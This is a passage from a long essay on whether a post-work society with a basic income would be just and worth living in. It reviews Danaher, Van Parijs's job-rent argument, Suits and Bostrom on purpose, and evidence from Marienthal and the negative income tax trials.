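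The usual remedy for a collective action problem is a rule that binds everyone, such as Parliament's shortening of the factory day, so Danaher's argument supports stricter labour laws at least as well as it supports the end of work. Danaher (2019) acknowledges this in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, writing that anyone who doubts that life without work would be better might naturally try to slow automation down and reform work from within. He therefore adds an "opportunity cost" claim, that people without jobs could flourish in ways they now can't, mainly through a life of games. In *The case for work* (2024), the Sydney philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty rejects the argument that bad jobs are a reason to abolish work. He thinks today's bad working conditions are so serious because work matters, and that this is a reason to organise it better.

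Domination is the feature most relevant to mandatory work. A law can limit what a manager does, but the waitress still can't afford to leave. Pettit draws this conclusion himself in an essay that Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues (2013) reprint in their anthology *Basic Income*. He argues that when times are hard and there are few employers, workers can't command a decent wage or resist petty abuse. Unions help, but he thinks the best protection is being able to quit and live on a basic income. Most people might well keep their jobs under such a scheme. Pettit's argument supports a right to leave, which is much less than Black wanted.

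### What jobs supply besides money

Working may also be good for people. In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the philosophers Gheaus and Herzog list four things besides pay that people get from jobs. Excellence is getting good at something and doing it well. Social contribution is being of use to others. Community is doing things together with people who are more or less one's equals, and recognition is earning the respect of others. A job can supply some of these without the others. A gravedigger can see that his work is useful and still have no company and little esteem. Workers who make cheap ornaments may enjoy each other's company while producing nothing that matters much.

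Gheaus and Herzog do not defend mandatory work, but they want a fair distribution of the jobs that supply these goods. They tie the goods to jobs mainly because people have little time outside work. Mastering a skill takes years, and a woman with a full-time job and two children has few free hours, so if she masters one, it will probably be at work. But her job is one of the main reasons she is short of time. Gheaus and Herzog concede that the link would weaken if people worked much less, and that a basic income would weaken it further. If the goods turn out to be hard to spread fairly through jobs, they count that as a reason for a basic income.

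Some of the goods of work are easier to get outside a job than others. Amateur cellists can achieve excellence, but a surgeon needs a hospital, patients and colleagues who will correct her, and few volunteers run anything on that scale. Choirs and lifeboat crews offer community, but people choose their choir, while a job puts them beside people they would not have chosen. Recognition depends on what other people admire. A pensioner can be well respected without a job, but a healthy man of thirty who doesn't want one usually isn't, though this might change if half his neighbours were in the same position. Sinnicks and Reeves, in *Recognition, Craft, and the Elusiveness of 'Good Work'* (2025), warn against treating recognition as the basis of good work, because the quality of the activity also matters, whatever anyone thinks of it.

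Contribution is the hardest benefit of work to replace. *Good Work*, a paper that criticises Gheaus and Herzog, argues that, for the most part, people want things like self-realisation from work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. People can contribute without a job, as volunteers do, but only if somebody needs their help, and machines could remove the need for volunteers as easily as the need for employees.

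None of this shows that anyone should have to work. A woman who wants what nursing offers can take a nursing job even if she has an income without it. To justify compulsion on these grounds, its defenders must also claim that many people would neglect the goods of work if nobody pushed them. That may be true of some people, but it is a claim about behaviour, and listing the goods of work is not evidence for it.

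### Whether to trust the wish to work

Cholbi accepts that most people say they want a job, a fact defenders of jobs can cite, and he mentions lottery winners who keep working with virtually no need for the money. But he argues that governments planning for a future with much less work should give this wish less weight than other wishes, because it is probably an adaptive preference, one that people form because unjust conditions have left them with few options.

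Cholbi explains the idea with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox is right to stop jumping, but he has no reason to change his mind about the grapes, since he has learned only that they hang too high. Cholbi thinks real people seldom go through the fox's disappointment, and instead grow up regarding some options as unthinkable for someone like them. If a society bars women from universities, many women there may have no wish to attend one, but that would be a poor reason to keep barring them. In the same way, people who have always needed a job to live, in a culture that praises hard work, may be unable to seriously consider life without one.

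Cholbi acknowledges that people form all their desires under conditions that are unjust in some way, and that not all of those desires are suspect. He therefore needs a way to separate desires that injustice shaped from those that merely arose while it was going on. The lottery winners are a problem for him because they no longer need a job and many still want one. He could reply that they absorbed the work ethic long before they won, but then it is hard to say what evidence would ever count against his view. His argument also applies to the desire not to work. A man who has had only dull, badly paid jobs may dream of never working again because he can no longer imagine good work, and by Cholbi's reasoning a government should discount his wish too. Danaher is more cautious on this point and prefers not to tell happy workers that they are deluded.

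### Whether a society can do without work

Deranty thinks a post-work society is an incoherent goal as well as an undesirable one. He argues in *Post-work society as an oxymoron* that human societies are necessarily work societies, so it is unrealistic to believe they could ever do without work. He also holds that well-organised work brings many benefits. In *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, an interview with Farsight, he says that work binds communities together.

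The charge of contradiction holds only if "work" includes unpaid care, since children will always need looking after. Weeks wants income to stop depending on jobs, and a society can do that while people still produce things.

A more serious version of the objection concerns who would do the necessary work that remains. *Post-Work Socialism* (2022), an essay in the socialist journal *Catalyst*, argues that supporters of a basic income take for granted the organised labour they claim to free people from. People could spend a basic income on bread, for example, only if someone still baked it. Reeves and Sinnicks (2022) add that some kinds of work seem completely resistant to automation and too essential to human life to disappear.

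Necessary work does not have to be compulsory, however. If nobody with a basic income will clean sewers for $20 an hour, the sewer company can offer $45 or buy a machine, so the work can get done without threatening anyone with destitution. This has a limit, because higher wages raise prices, which reduces what the basic income can buy. If too many people stopped working, the payment would no longer cover a decent life. Even within that limit, the people who clean the sewers may ask why they should support neighbours who don't work.

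### Surfers and job rents

In 1971 Hawaii made newcomers wait a year before they could claim welfare. The measure targeted hippies who had come for the beaches, and State Senator Wadsworth Yee said there must be "no parasites in paradise". The reciprocity objection is the philosophical version of his complaint.

The American philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. He measured advantage by "primary goods" such as income, which people need whatever their aims in life. By that measure, a man who surfs all day off Malibu seems to be among the people society should help most, because he has no income. To avoid this result, Rawls suggested in 1988 counting leisure as a primary good. If a standard working day is eight hours, a worker has sixteen hours of leisure and the surfer has twenty-four. Rawls stipulated that the surfer's extra eight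 hours are worth as much as all the primary goods of the worst-off full-time worker, so the surfer is not badly off and must support himself. In a later text, which Widerquist and colleagues reprint, Rawls added that society must then make sure fruitful work is available.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs replied in "Why Surfers Should Be Fed" (1991), also in the anthology. He imagines two equally talented people, Crazy, who wants a high income, and Lazy, who would rather have free time. Each receives an equal plot of land, but Crazy farms both plots and pays Lazy what his is worth. Lazy now has an income without working, and he has taken nothing that belonged to Crazy. Van Parijs concludes that people who use more than an equal share of society's external resources, meaning land and inherited wealth, owe a payment to those who use less. These payments would be small, though, because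 he estimated gifts and inheritances at only 10 to 15 percent of national income, and heavy taxes would shrink them.

So he added jobs. Many employers pay more than it takes to fill their posts, because replacing trained staff is expensive or because well-paid staff work harder. More people therefore want jobs at the going wage than can get them, which makes a job a scarce asset, like a plot of good land. The job rent is the difference between what a job pays and what it would pay if wages fell until there were only as many takers as jobs.

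Take ten equally skilled people and six jobs that each pay $500 a week. At $500 all ten want a job. If the wage fell, some would lose interest, and at $300 exactly six would still want one. Then:

job rent = $500 − $300 = $200 per job

total job rent = 6 × $200 = $1,200

equal share = $1,200 ÷ 10 = $120 per person

Each worker pays $200 in tax, gets $120 back and ends up with $420. The four people without jobs get $120 each. Workers therefore have $300 more than people without jobs, which is the wage at which people would have filled the jobs anyway. The $120 that everyone receives is their share in the scarce jobs.

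Suppose one of the four, Sam, surfs all day and wouldn't take a job even at $500. He still gets $120. According to Van Parijs, Sam is not living off the workers, because the money is his share of an asset that the six would otherwise keep. If there were enough jobs for everyone who wanted one, and all were equally good, the rent would be zero and Sam would get nothing from this source. Van Parijs accepts that, but he thinks large rents exist even at full employment, because many people in bad jobs would take better ones at the present pay.

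No government can observe the $300, so Van Parijs settles for taxing wages in general, which he calls a "handy second-best". This tax falls on a night nurse whose job few people want as well as on a television presenter whose job thousands want. The scheme also depends on most people continuing to work, so Van Parijs wants society to uphold a strong work ethos. Birnbaum (2011), in *Should surfers be ostracized?*, examines how the scheme fits with that ethos. The fit is awkward because the state would pay Sam to surf while encouraging his neighbours to disapprove of him.

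### Replies to the job-rent argument

Jon Elster had raised the basic objection five years earlier, in reply to *A Capitalist Road to Communism* (van der Veen and Van Parijs 1986), which proposed a high unconditional income within a capitalist economy. Elster said that people who are fit to work treat others unfairly if they live on what those others produce (quoted in Widerquist 2006, *Who Exploits Who?*). Van Parijs had this objection in mind when he described surfers as living off job rents. But even if the job-rent argument gives Sam a right to the $120, other people still grew and cooked the food he buys with it.

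Stuart White, a British political theorist, stated the objection more exactly in 1997, in an article that Widerquist and colleagues include. His principle is that people who willingly enjoy the economic benefits of social cooperation should make a productive contribution if they are able. He does not require them to put in as much as they take out, because that would punish people with little talent or poor health. He then separates the sources of Van Parijs's basic income. Nobody made the land, so everyone can claim a share of its value without working. Jobs exist only because people cooperate, so a share in job rents is a benefit of cooperation and should go only to people willing to contribute. In the example, White would pay the three who looked for work and couldn't find it, but not Sam.

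The philosopher Gijs van Donselaar gives another reason to refuse Sam. He calls a relationship parasitic if one person would be better off without the other, while the other would be worse off alone. Sam never wanted one of the six jobs, so without him the workers would lose nothing and save his $120. Widerquist answers that most of van Donselaar's conclusions depend on two-person examples with very specific preferences, and that requiring people to work can itself lead to exploitation. Employers can easily underpay someone who must accept any job or lose his benefits. This is a strong argument against harsh work requirements, but it doesn't give Sam a claim of his own.

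Allègre (2024), in *Should parasites own a share of paradise?*, accepts common ownership but argues that it gives people only a right to use a resource, not a right to an income from it. The French economist compares land to a tennis court that belongs to all the residents of a building. Each of them may play on it, but none may rent out their hours to strangers. Applied to the six jobs, this would mean that the nine people who want to work take turns. Each would work two-thirds of the time and earn about $333 a week, and Sam would get nothing.

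Allègre also points out an odd result of Van Parijs's scheme. If settlers discovered more good land, Lazy's plot would lose its scarcity value and his income would fall, although the community had become richer. Sam's income would likewise fall if four more jobs appeared. Allègre also cites public opinion. In the latest World Values Survey, which interviewed representative samples between 2017 and 2022, an average of 70 percent of people across 79 countries agreed that work is an obligation to society. He infers that welfare systems should respect this view if they are to be generous. He would pay people first and impose sanctions only on those who plainly refuse to contribute. Sam might lose his money under this policy, but most claimants would be spared the usual checks. The survey is good evidence of what voters will support, but a majority can be wrong about what is fair.

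### If machines do the work

If machines take over everything the six workers did, Elster's objection no longer applies, because Sam wouldn't be living off the labour of others. Van Parijs's argument loses its basis too. Without jobs there are no job rents, so the $120 would have to come from the machines.

White imagines five people who live on a desert island, build machines and die, after which five newcomers find the machines. White thinks the newcomers may treat the machines like land, and that each may claim an equal share without working, since no living person made them. He believed this exception would add only modestly to a basic income. In a largely automated economy it could cover much more, though living people would still design some of the machines and finance others. They could object to a tax that pays for Sam's surfing, but their objection is partly a claim about property,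 and it does not always favour the owner. An heir who lives on dividends from inherited robots contributes no more than Sam does, so anyone who thinks Sam should work ought to think the heir should too.

Automation also makes it hard to maintain Allègre's distinction between using a thing and drawing an income from it. Someone who won't dig gains little from the right to use a field, but the right to use an automatic bakery for an hour a week amounts to a right to free bread.

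The reciprocity objection would still apply wherever people had to do some of the work. Say the ten people need 60 hours of care a week that no machine can give. If they share it equally, each does six hours. If Sam refuses, the other nine each do an extra forty minutes, and Sam would be wrong to refuse, as White's principle implies. His offence is now fairly small, but the care may not be shared so evenly. Boston Review's *After Work* notes that women still do most work of this kind. If two women did all 60 hours, they would each work thirty hours a week while the other eight people did none. A basic income alone would not prevent this. A duty to do six hours of care would be much easier to defend than a duty to hold a full-time job.

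How strongly people would still object to paying those who don't work may depend on where the money comes from. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who opposes paying the able-bodied to be idle, observed that Americans don't resent Alaska's yearly oil payments because they see them as income from property. People might likewise accept a dividend from publicly owned machines, though this doesn't explain how the public would come to own them.

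Some people may mind having nothing to contribute, even when nobody requires them to contribute. The philosopher Michael Sandel uses the term "contributive justice" for the recognition people deserve for their part in society. In a discussion with Acemoglu, described in Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, he traced much of the anger at elites to working people seeing money and prestige go to those who manage money instead of those who make useful things. A worker with that grievance would get little comfort from a generous payment she received because nobody needed her any more, but forcing her into a job that a machine could do better would not make her needed either.

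## Whether life without work would be worth living: games, purpose and their critics, 1978 to today

A basic income could replace the wages that people lose to machines, but they would still need something worth doing. The economist Daniel Susskind writes in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) that people often say paid work provides meaning as well as income, but use "meaning" inconsistently, to refer to a sense of purpose, self-fulfilment or a direction in life. Philosophers have mostly asked the narrower question of whether anything would be worth striving for if machines could do it all better. The philosopher Bernard Suits answered in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that games would be.

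### What a game is

The hero of Suits's book is the idle Grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who has played all summer and would rather starve in winter than work. He defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A longer version of the definition has four parts: a goal, permitted means, rules and an attitude. Yorke (2019) examines it clause by clause in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*.

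In golf the goal is to get a ball into a hole. Suits calls this goal "prelusory", from the Latin for game, because one can describe it without mentioning golf. According to an essay in The Marginalian (2026), one can't describe winning at golf without the rules. The rules forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in, so the golfer must use less efficient ones. The attitude is her willingness to follow these rules because there would be no golf without them. Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, adds that a mountaineer would likewise refuse a helicopter ride to the summit.

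Each part of the definition rules something out. Ring-a-ring o' roses is not a game, because the children have no goal and know how it ends. A fight to the death is not a game if nothing limits the means. A delivery driver who keeps to the speed limit has a goal and obeys a rule that slows him down, but he isn't playing, because he obeys it to avoid a fine. Yorke reports an objection from the philosopher John Tasioulas that a war fought under humanitarian law would count as a game, since the law forbids efficient methods such as bombing civilians. But soldiers who obey that law do so to spare civilians, not to make the war a better challenge, so the attitude clause seems to exclude such a war.

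### Why Suits thought only games would remain

Suits then imagines a Utopia in which thought-controlled machines do all the work. Yachts and diamonds are free, doctors can cure every mental disturbance, and scientists have nothing left to discover. Suits calls an activity work if people do it for the sake of something else, and nobody in Utopia has to work in this sense.

Suits didn't think people could be happy just having what they want. A scientist who solves a great problem feels let down and looks for another one, which he compares to the despair of Alexander the Great when he had no more worlds to conquer. People need to strive, and where nothing is difficult they can strive only by making things difficult on purpose. Someone who could have a house by snapping her fingers might build one with a saw and hammer, because that takes skill. By Suits's definition, her carpentry is a game.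 He concluded that a life of games is the "ideal of existence".

A reviewer of *The Grasshopper* doubted in 2018 that games would be all that was left in Utopia, and gave learning an instrument as a counterexample, since it is hard to see what the unnecessary obstacle would be. Suppose Ruth, a piano teacher, wants to play a Schubert sonata, and a machine could put the skill into her brain overnight. If she practises for two years instead because she wants the challenge, her practice is a game, just as climbing is for a mountaineer who refuses a helicopter. But when she plays the sonata, she isn't refusing a quicker way to do it, because if a machine made the same sounds, Ruth wouldn't be playing. So learning the piano could become a game in Utopia, while playing it would still be worth doing without being a game.

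Hurka accepts most of Suits's account of games, but he counts achievement as one human good alongside pleasure, understanding and love. Yorke also cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks games are not rich enough to make life in Utopia worth living. These are disagreements about what is valuable, and no experiment could settle them. The sonata example supports Hurka. Suits gives a good reason to think that achievement in Utopia would come mainly from games, but he doesn't show that achievement is all anyone would have.

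The same reviewer also raises a factual objection to Suits's claim that sexual partners would be as easy to come by in Utopia as yachts. Partners have wishes of their own, and even a tennis player needs somebody who feels like playing, which no machine could guarantee. This need for willing partners also makes Utopia less bleak, because people would still have to win each other's friendship.

Yorke's main objection is that Suits relies on games nobody has invented yet, which are supposed to absorb as much energy as earning a living does now. People today can't know what those games would be like to play, so they have no good reason to accept that a life spent on them would be ideal.

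### Suits's own doubt

Suits himself raises a doubt at the end of *The Grasshopper*. The Grasshopper has a vision in which the people of Utopia decide that if their lives are merely games, they are scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-made ones, and they ban the machines. In time they forget that building houses was ever a game.

Suits returned to the doubt in a sequel, *Return of the Grasshopper*, which appeared in full only in 2023, sixteen years after his death. According to *Grasshoppers in the House* (Sailors, 2023), he argues in the sequel that people in Utopia who love their work for its own sake are playing a game without knowing it. He had defended this possibility in 1970 with a story about a businessman, J. B. Lovegold, who keeps a weak competitor in business because he enjoys the contest, and eventually realises that he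 has been playing a game for over a year. In the sequel Suits calls make-believe jobs "occupational methadone", which would wean people off real ones. At the end some work-loving Ants beg the Grasshoppers for something to do, and those who learn to enjoy games live happily while the others die.

This doesn't really remove the doubt. Lovegold is pleased to learn that he has been playing. Suits may be right to call the work of the people in the vision a game, but they are unhappy about that because they want somebody to need the houses they build.

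Yorke attributes the despair to the transition. He expects that the first people to enter Utopia would have grown up valuing work, and some might kill themselves, while later generations would be comfortable there. He compares the newcomers to retirees, some of whom flourish while others feel useless. This is a factual prediction, and its truth probably depends a good deal on how people grow up.

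### Danaher on keeping up with machines

Danaher thinks the labour market makes work bad for most people, but he worries about automation outside the workplace. *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017) asks what people would do with their lives, leaving aside how to share the gains from automation. A chemist who no longer needs a salary might happily go on doing research, but not if machines make all the discoveries. Danaher later called this a paradox, because machines good enough to free people from jobs may also take over the science and charity they hoped to pursue instead. Even machines that only help may make a task so easy that the result owes little to the person.

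His solution in 2017 was for people to integrate with technology, for instance by enhancing their abilities, so that they could keep contributing. He soon found two problems. Nobody knows whether the enhancements will arrive in time, or at all. And if they work, enhanced people become employable again, which could draw them back into the job market he wanted them to escape.

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, compares two futures. In the "Cyborg Utopia", people fuse with machines to stay relevant. In the "Virtual Utopia", which he prefers, people let machines run the world while they retreat into virtual worlds. As a cyborg, Ruth could play as well as any machine, at least until someone built a better one. In the Virtual Utopia, she would play for the sake of the performance, so it would no longer matter that machines play better.

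### Three arguments for withdrawal

Danaher defends this retreat in his chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*. He adopts Suits's definition of a game but adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no larger purpose and the players know it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had suggested that religion and consumerism are already games in which people score points. Danaher replies that believers don't regard what they do as trivial. A game that is trivial in his sense can still involve real skill, friendship and pain.

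Danaher's main argument is about craft. People who devote themselves to doing something well, such as blacksmiths and chess masters, are flourishing, but the need to earn a living gets in their way. As the sociologist Richard Sennett argues, the profit motive pushes makers toward mediocre mass production. Craft should do better in a world of games, where nobody would have to sell anything. Danaher also takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre the idea that people can be brave or honest only within some particular activity, which can be a football match as well as a war. Amateur players who turn up every week are good evidence that people take games seriously without pay. But usefulness also keeps up standards in many crafts. A surgeon knows she has operated well because her patient recovers, and someone who operated only in a simulation would be following standards copied from hospitals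 where operating well mattered.

Danaher's second argument comes from Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). Arendt separated labour, which keeps people alive, from work, which builds lasting things, and from action, in which people do something new in the company of others. She ranked action highest and thought the modern economy was reducing everything to labour. Danaher suggests that withdrawal would free people for action in games and politics, as leisure did for the citizens of ancient Greece. He doesn't rely much on this argument, and the comparison with Greece is awkward because Greek citizens' debates about going to war mattered only because the citizens made the decision. People who had left everything important to machines could still hold debates, but they would decide much less.

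The last argument defends idleness. The philosopher Brian O'Connor rejects Immanuel Kant's view that people have a duty to develop their talents. Danaher follows O'Connor in arguing that idle people are freer, because they can choose how to live without pleasing an employer, and because they are harder to manipulate when they need neither money nor status. This argument fits poorly with the one about craft, since mastering a skill such as the piano takes sustained effort. Danaher could say that people may choose either life, but he would then need to show that both are good, and he could not appeal to mastery to defend the idle one.

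### Danaher's replies to his critics

Danaher expects readers to find this life impoverished, since people would no longer help to cure diseases or make discoveries. He answers that different lives contain different mixtures of goods, which are hard to rank. He also argues that people may have a duty to step aside. If driverless cars are safer, it is wrong to insist on driving, and it would be just as wrong to insist on doing medical research if humans only slowed it down. This is a strong argument for letting machines take over such work, but a retired researcher can accept it and still have lost something.

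Other critics would call withdrawal selfish. Danaher opens with the *hikikomori*, roughly half a million young people in Japan who shut themselves away at home, but he isn't recommending isolation. He thinks that jobs take people away from their families more than games would, and that withdrawal looks selfish only where other people have to work to support it. That is true, but his case then depends on machines doing nearly all the necessary work.

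People might also chase fame instead of money. Danaher replies that people would want status less if it no longer brought economic security, and that removing one pressure is an improvement even if another remains. The evidence from amateur sport on whether status would matter less is mixed, since some amateurs cheat to win prizes worth almost nothing.

### Bostrom's two kinds of redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) takes the problem further than Danaher. He supposes that people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that most earlier utopias still had problems but handled them better, whereas Bostrom asks what would happen if there were none.

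Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs human workers, from deep redundancy, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Under shallow redundancy, Ruth loses her pupils' fees but has an income from elsewhere. Machines play better than she does, but so do the great pianists whose recordings any amateur can already buy, and most amateurs go on playing. She still has to practise to improve. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, reports that Bostrom thinks such a society would need a "leisure culture" that teaches people to enjoy hobbies, art, nature and conversation. Hammerton finds this persuasive, partly because Bostrom describes historical societies that had something like it.

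Deep redundancy would also affect what people do in their free time. Nobody would need to exercise, because tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept. Nobody would need to study, because an AI could edit new knowledge and skills into their brains. Ruth could wake up able to play the sonata, and she could get any other result of her two years of practice without practicing.

Bostrom gives several answers to the loss of purpose. The most basic is pleasure, which Ruth could feel without a piano and in amounts nobody feels now. The next is the quality of her experience. With an improved mind she might hear things in Schubert that no living listener can, so her pleasure would be a response to something beautiful. She could also be active, playing because she enjoys it, even if she had acquired the skill overnight.

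None of this gives Ruth a goal, so Bostrom adds "artificial purpose". She could decide to learn the next sonata without brain editing, or an AI could set her challenges at the limit of her abilities. This is essentially Suits's answer, and it has the weakness Suits saw, which is that Ruth knows she could drop the goal tomorrow and nothing would go wrong.

The most promising layer is the purposes that people give each other. Say Ruth's sister wants Ruth to play at her wedding. No machine can do that for her, however well it plays, because her sister wants Ruth in particular. Her effort is useful here, for a reason that nobody invented to pass the time. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) notes that much of Bostrom's book is about how social life could supply purpose in this way. But this protects less than it seems to, because the sister might be just as happy with a performance that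 Ruth learned overnight. Ruth would have a reason to practise only if her sister cared how she learned it. Bostrom also assumes that people could alter human nature at will, so they could lose such preferences as easily as keep them.

Bostrom also asks whether such a life could be meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life is directed toward the good in a way that produces something of value. Hammerton explains that a person in deep utopia would fall short on this theory, because machines could produce anything of value without her. Bostrom replies that she could still be virtuous and love the good things around her, and asks why that isn't enough. On his own theory, meaning comes from a purpose that covers much of a person's life and has its source outside her everyday concerns, so producing something is only one way to have a meaningful life.

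Hammerton complains that Bostrom neither defends this theory against its rivals nor explains how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes blunter reviews, including one whose writer protests that Bostrom breaks off on page 427 without answering his question. Bayesian Investor thinks Bostrom's best reply is his brief remark that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. The need for purpose may be an adaptation to recent conditions that would fade in people who lived for millions of years. Cholbi makes a similar claim about the desire for a job.

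Chace, another reviewer, doubts the premise. In the past every solved problem revealed several new ones, and Chace expects this to continue, so that life keeps getting a little better without ever running out of problems. But new problems would keep people useful only if people could solve some of them better than machines.

### Nozick's machines

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its users any experiences they choose while they float in a tank, unaware that none of it is happening. He thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and not to confine themselves to a reality that people made up.

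This is a serious objection to pleasure as an answer to the loss of purpose, but it has less force against games. Ruth knows that she is playing a game, her opponents are real people, and the skill she gains is hers. People may also refuse to plug in partly because they don't want to give up the life they already have. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students, for a 2010 article, to suppose that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Among those who learned nothing about what their real lives would be like, close to half chose to stay.

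Nozick's less famous "result machine" is closer to deep redundancy. It brings about in the real world whatever its user would have brought about, and Nozick objected that it would live people's lives for them. Yorke replies that anyone who owned one could cure every cancer with it and would need an extraordinary reason not to. He adds that every machine saves effort, and nobody thinks mending trousers with a sewing machine is less authentic than using a needle. Yorke is clearly right about cancer. Ruth has lost nothing if she only wanted to hear the sonata, but if she wanted to learn it, the machine hasn't given her what she wanted.

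### Dependence

A life of games would also depend on whoever runs the machines. Danaher lists manipulation and domination among the main threats from automation, and he argues for idleness partly because idle people are harder to manipulate. But the people in his Virtual Utopia would spend their days in worlds that somebody else built and could change. Pettit considers people unfree if someone could interfere with them at will. By that test, the people in Danaher's utopia might be worse off than the waitress with a kind manager, who can at least look for another restaurant. If one company supplied the virtual world, the friends in it and the income to live on, Ruth would have no alternative. Few people dispute that it's bad to live at someone else's mercy, but the objection also assumes that the systems' owners would have that power over users. Different ownership or strong legal rights could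 prevent that.

### Being needed and the dignity of work

Critics of a life without work most often argue that people need to matter to others. An essay in the New Statesman argues that a society without work would undermine the relationships, with one another and with the environment, that make life meaningful. This is partly a factual claim, and a plausible one, because a village whose members never needed each other's help might become a village of strangers. The wedding example suggests that people could still need each other without jobs. But a wedding lasts one afternoon, while a nurse is useful to other people every working day, and Bostrom doesn't show that weddings and friendships would make people matter to others as much as such work does.

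The Catholic Church bases its defence of work on its view of human nature. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981) Pope John Paul II taught that people share in God's creation through their work, and that its dignity comes first from the person doing it and only then from what they produce. If that is true, a machine that makes a better table does not make the carpenter's work pointless. In January 2025 the Vatican applied this teaching to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, which repeats Pope Francis's warning against letting technology increasingly replace human work. In May his successor, Leo XIV, told the cardinals he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution, and that AI was raising new challenges for human dignity and labour. In October he wrote in *Dilexi te*, a letter about the poor, that the most important way to help disadvantaged people is to help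 them find a good job.

This is an objection of principle to a post-work economy, so evidence that people were happy without jobs would not answer it. But it is mainly an objection to depriving people of work, and John Paul II meant more by work than employment. A man who grows vegetables for his neighbours or looks after his mother is working in the Pope's sense, even if nobody pays him. The teaching is therefore much easier to reconcile with a society in which jobs are optional and people still do things for each other than with Danaher's trivial games or deep redundancy.

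Leisure also has religious defenders. The German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper argued in *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* (1948) that leisure is more than rest from work, and that at its heart is worship, which people do for its own sake. If he is right, at least one activity would survive full automation without becoming a game. A machine could sing hymns much better than some congregations, but if it sang in their place, the people in the pews would no longer be worshipping.

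## What unemployment, windfalls and cash trials show, 1933 to 2025

Whether people would feel useless without jobs is partly a factual question. Nobody has lived in a post-work economy, so researchers have studied the closest groups they could find, including unemployed people, lottery winners, and people who received monthly payments in trials. None of these groups is a very close match, since unemployed people have free time but little money, and lottery winners have money but most people around them still go to work.

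### Marienthal and the cost of unemployment

The textile factory at Marienthal, 25 kilometres south of Vienna, closed in 1930 and left most of the village without work. Late in 1931 a team of young researchers arrived to study the village's 478 families. The Austrian socialist leader Otto Bauer had suggested the project to find out whether long unemployment made workers revolutionary or apathetic. Clavey (2019) argues that later admirers of the study have largely overlooked these political origins.

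*Marienthal*, published by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel in 1933, reported that unemployment made villagers apathetic. The village library had stopped charging for loans, yet people borrowed only about half as many books in 1931 as in 1929. Many men no longer carried a watch. When asked to account for each hour of a day, they could remember little apart from getting up, eating and going to bed. The women still had households to run, on much less money, and kept more of a routine. The researchers described a vicious circle in which people with fewer opportunities came to want less, and then stopped using the opportunities they had left.

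*Marienthal* is the classic evidence that unlimited free time makes people miserable, but the villagers were also very poor. The families the researchers called "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, while the most apathetic had about 19. Villagers could also lose their relief for working, as one man did after he helped to fell trees in return for firewood. So the study can't separate the effect of having nothing to do from the effects of poverty and of being forbidden to earn money.

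Later researchers tried to separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of losing income by following the same people for years. In 1998 Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann used a German survey that asks people every year to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They compared each man's ratings in years when he had a job with his ratings in years when he was unemployed, and adjusted for the change in his income. Men's ratings fell when they were unemployed, and the loss of income explained only a small part of the fall. In other estimates from the same survey, the rest of the fall was between half a point and a full point, which is a lot on a scale where most people answer 6, 7 or 8.

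To explain this, Jahoda later proposed that a job also gives people a timetable, contact with others outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity, all of which the unemployed lose along with the wage.

Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans to rate how they felt during each part of the previous day, as Kahneman's team had asked working women in Texas. The unemployed felt sadder than employed people doing the same things, and they were less satisfied with their lives. But averaged over the whole day, both groups felt about equally good, because the unemployed spent working hours on things more pleasant than work. Unemployment seems to lower people's satisfaction with their lives more than it worsens their daily mood.

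### The negative income tax trials

The American government's trials of a negative income tax, which began in New Jersey in 1968, gave poor families money without requiring them to be out of work. Each family had a guarantee, the amount it received if it earned nothing, and a reduction rate, the share of its earnings that the government subtracted:

payment = guarantee − reduction rate × earnings

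According to *The negative income tax* (1981), the average guarantee was about equal to the poverty line, which was $6,191 for a family of four in 1977, and payments fell by an average of 50 cents for each dollar earned. On those terms, a family of four that earned $4,000 received $4,191, for a total income of $8,191. Payments stopped once earnings reached $12,382. Economists expected people to work less because they had more money and kept only 50 cents of each extra dollar they earned.

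Munnell lists four trials. The one in New Jersey and Pennsylvania had 1,357 households and ended in 1972. Another covered 809 rural families in Iowa and North Carolina from 1969 to 1973, and a third covered 1,780 black households in Gary, Indiana, from 1971 to 1974. The largest, in Seattle and Denver, began in 1970 and had about 4,800 families. The economist Philip Robins combined the four in 1985 and estimated that husbands worked 89 fewer hours a year (5 percent, or less than two hours a week), wives 117 fewer (21 percent) and single mothers 123 fewer (13 percent).

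Canada ran a similar trial, Mincome, in Manitoba from 1974 to 1978. It guaranteed a family of four between C$3,800 and C$5,800 a year, depending on the plan. The money for research ran out, nobody wrote a final report, and much of the data stayed on paper. The trial then gained a reputation for hardly reducing work.

Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, went back to the paper records and concluded that this reputation was wrong. They recovered enough missing households to enlarge the Winnipeg sample by 65 percent, to 821 couples. They also restored the half of the New Jersey families that the original analysts had left out, often because the couple had separated or missed interviews. Their estimates for couples compare families that were offered the payments with families that were not:

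| Trial | Husbands' hours per year | Wives' hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | −173 (10%) | −101 (21%) |
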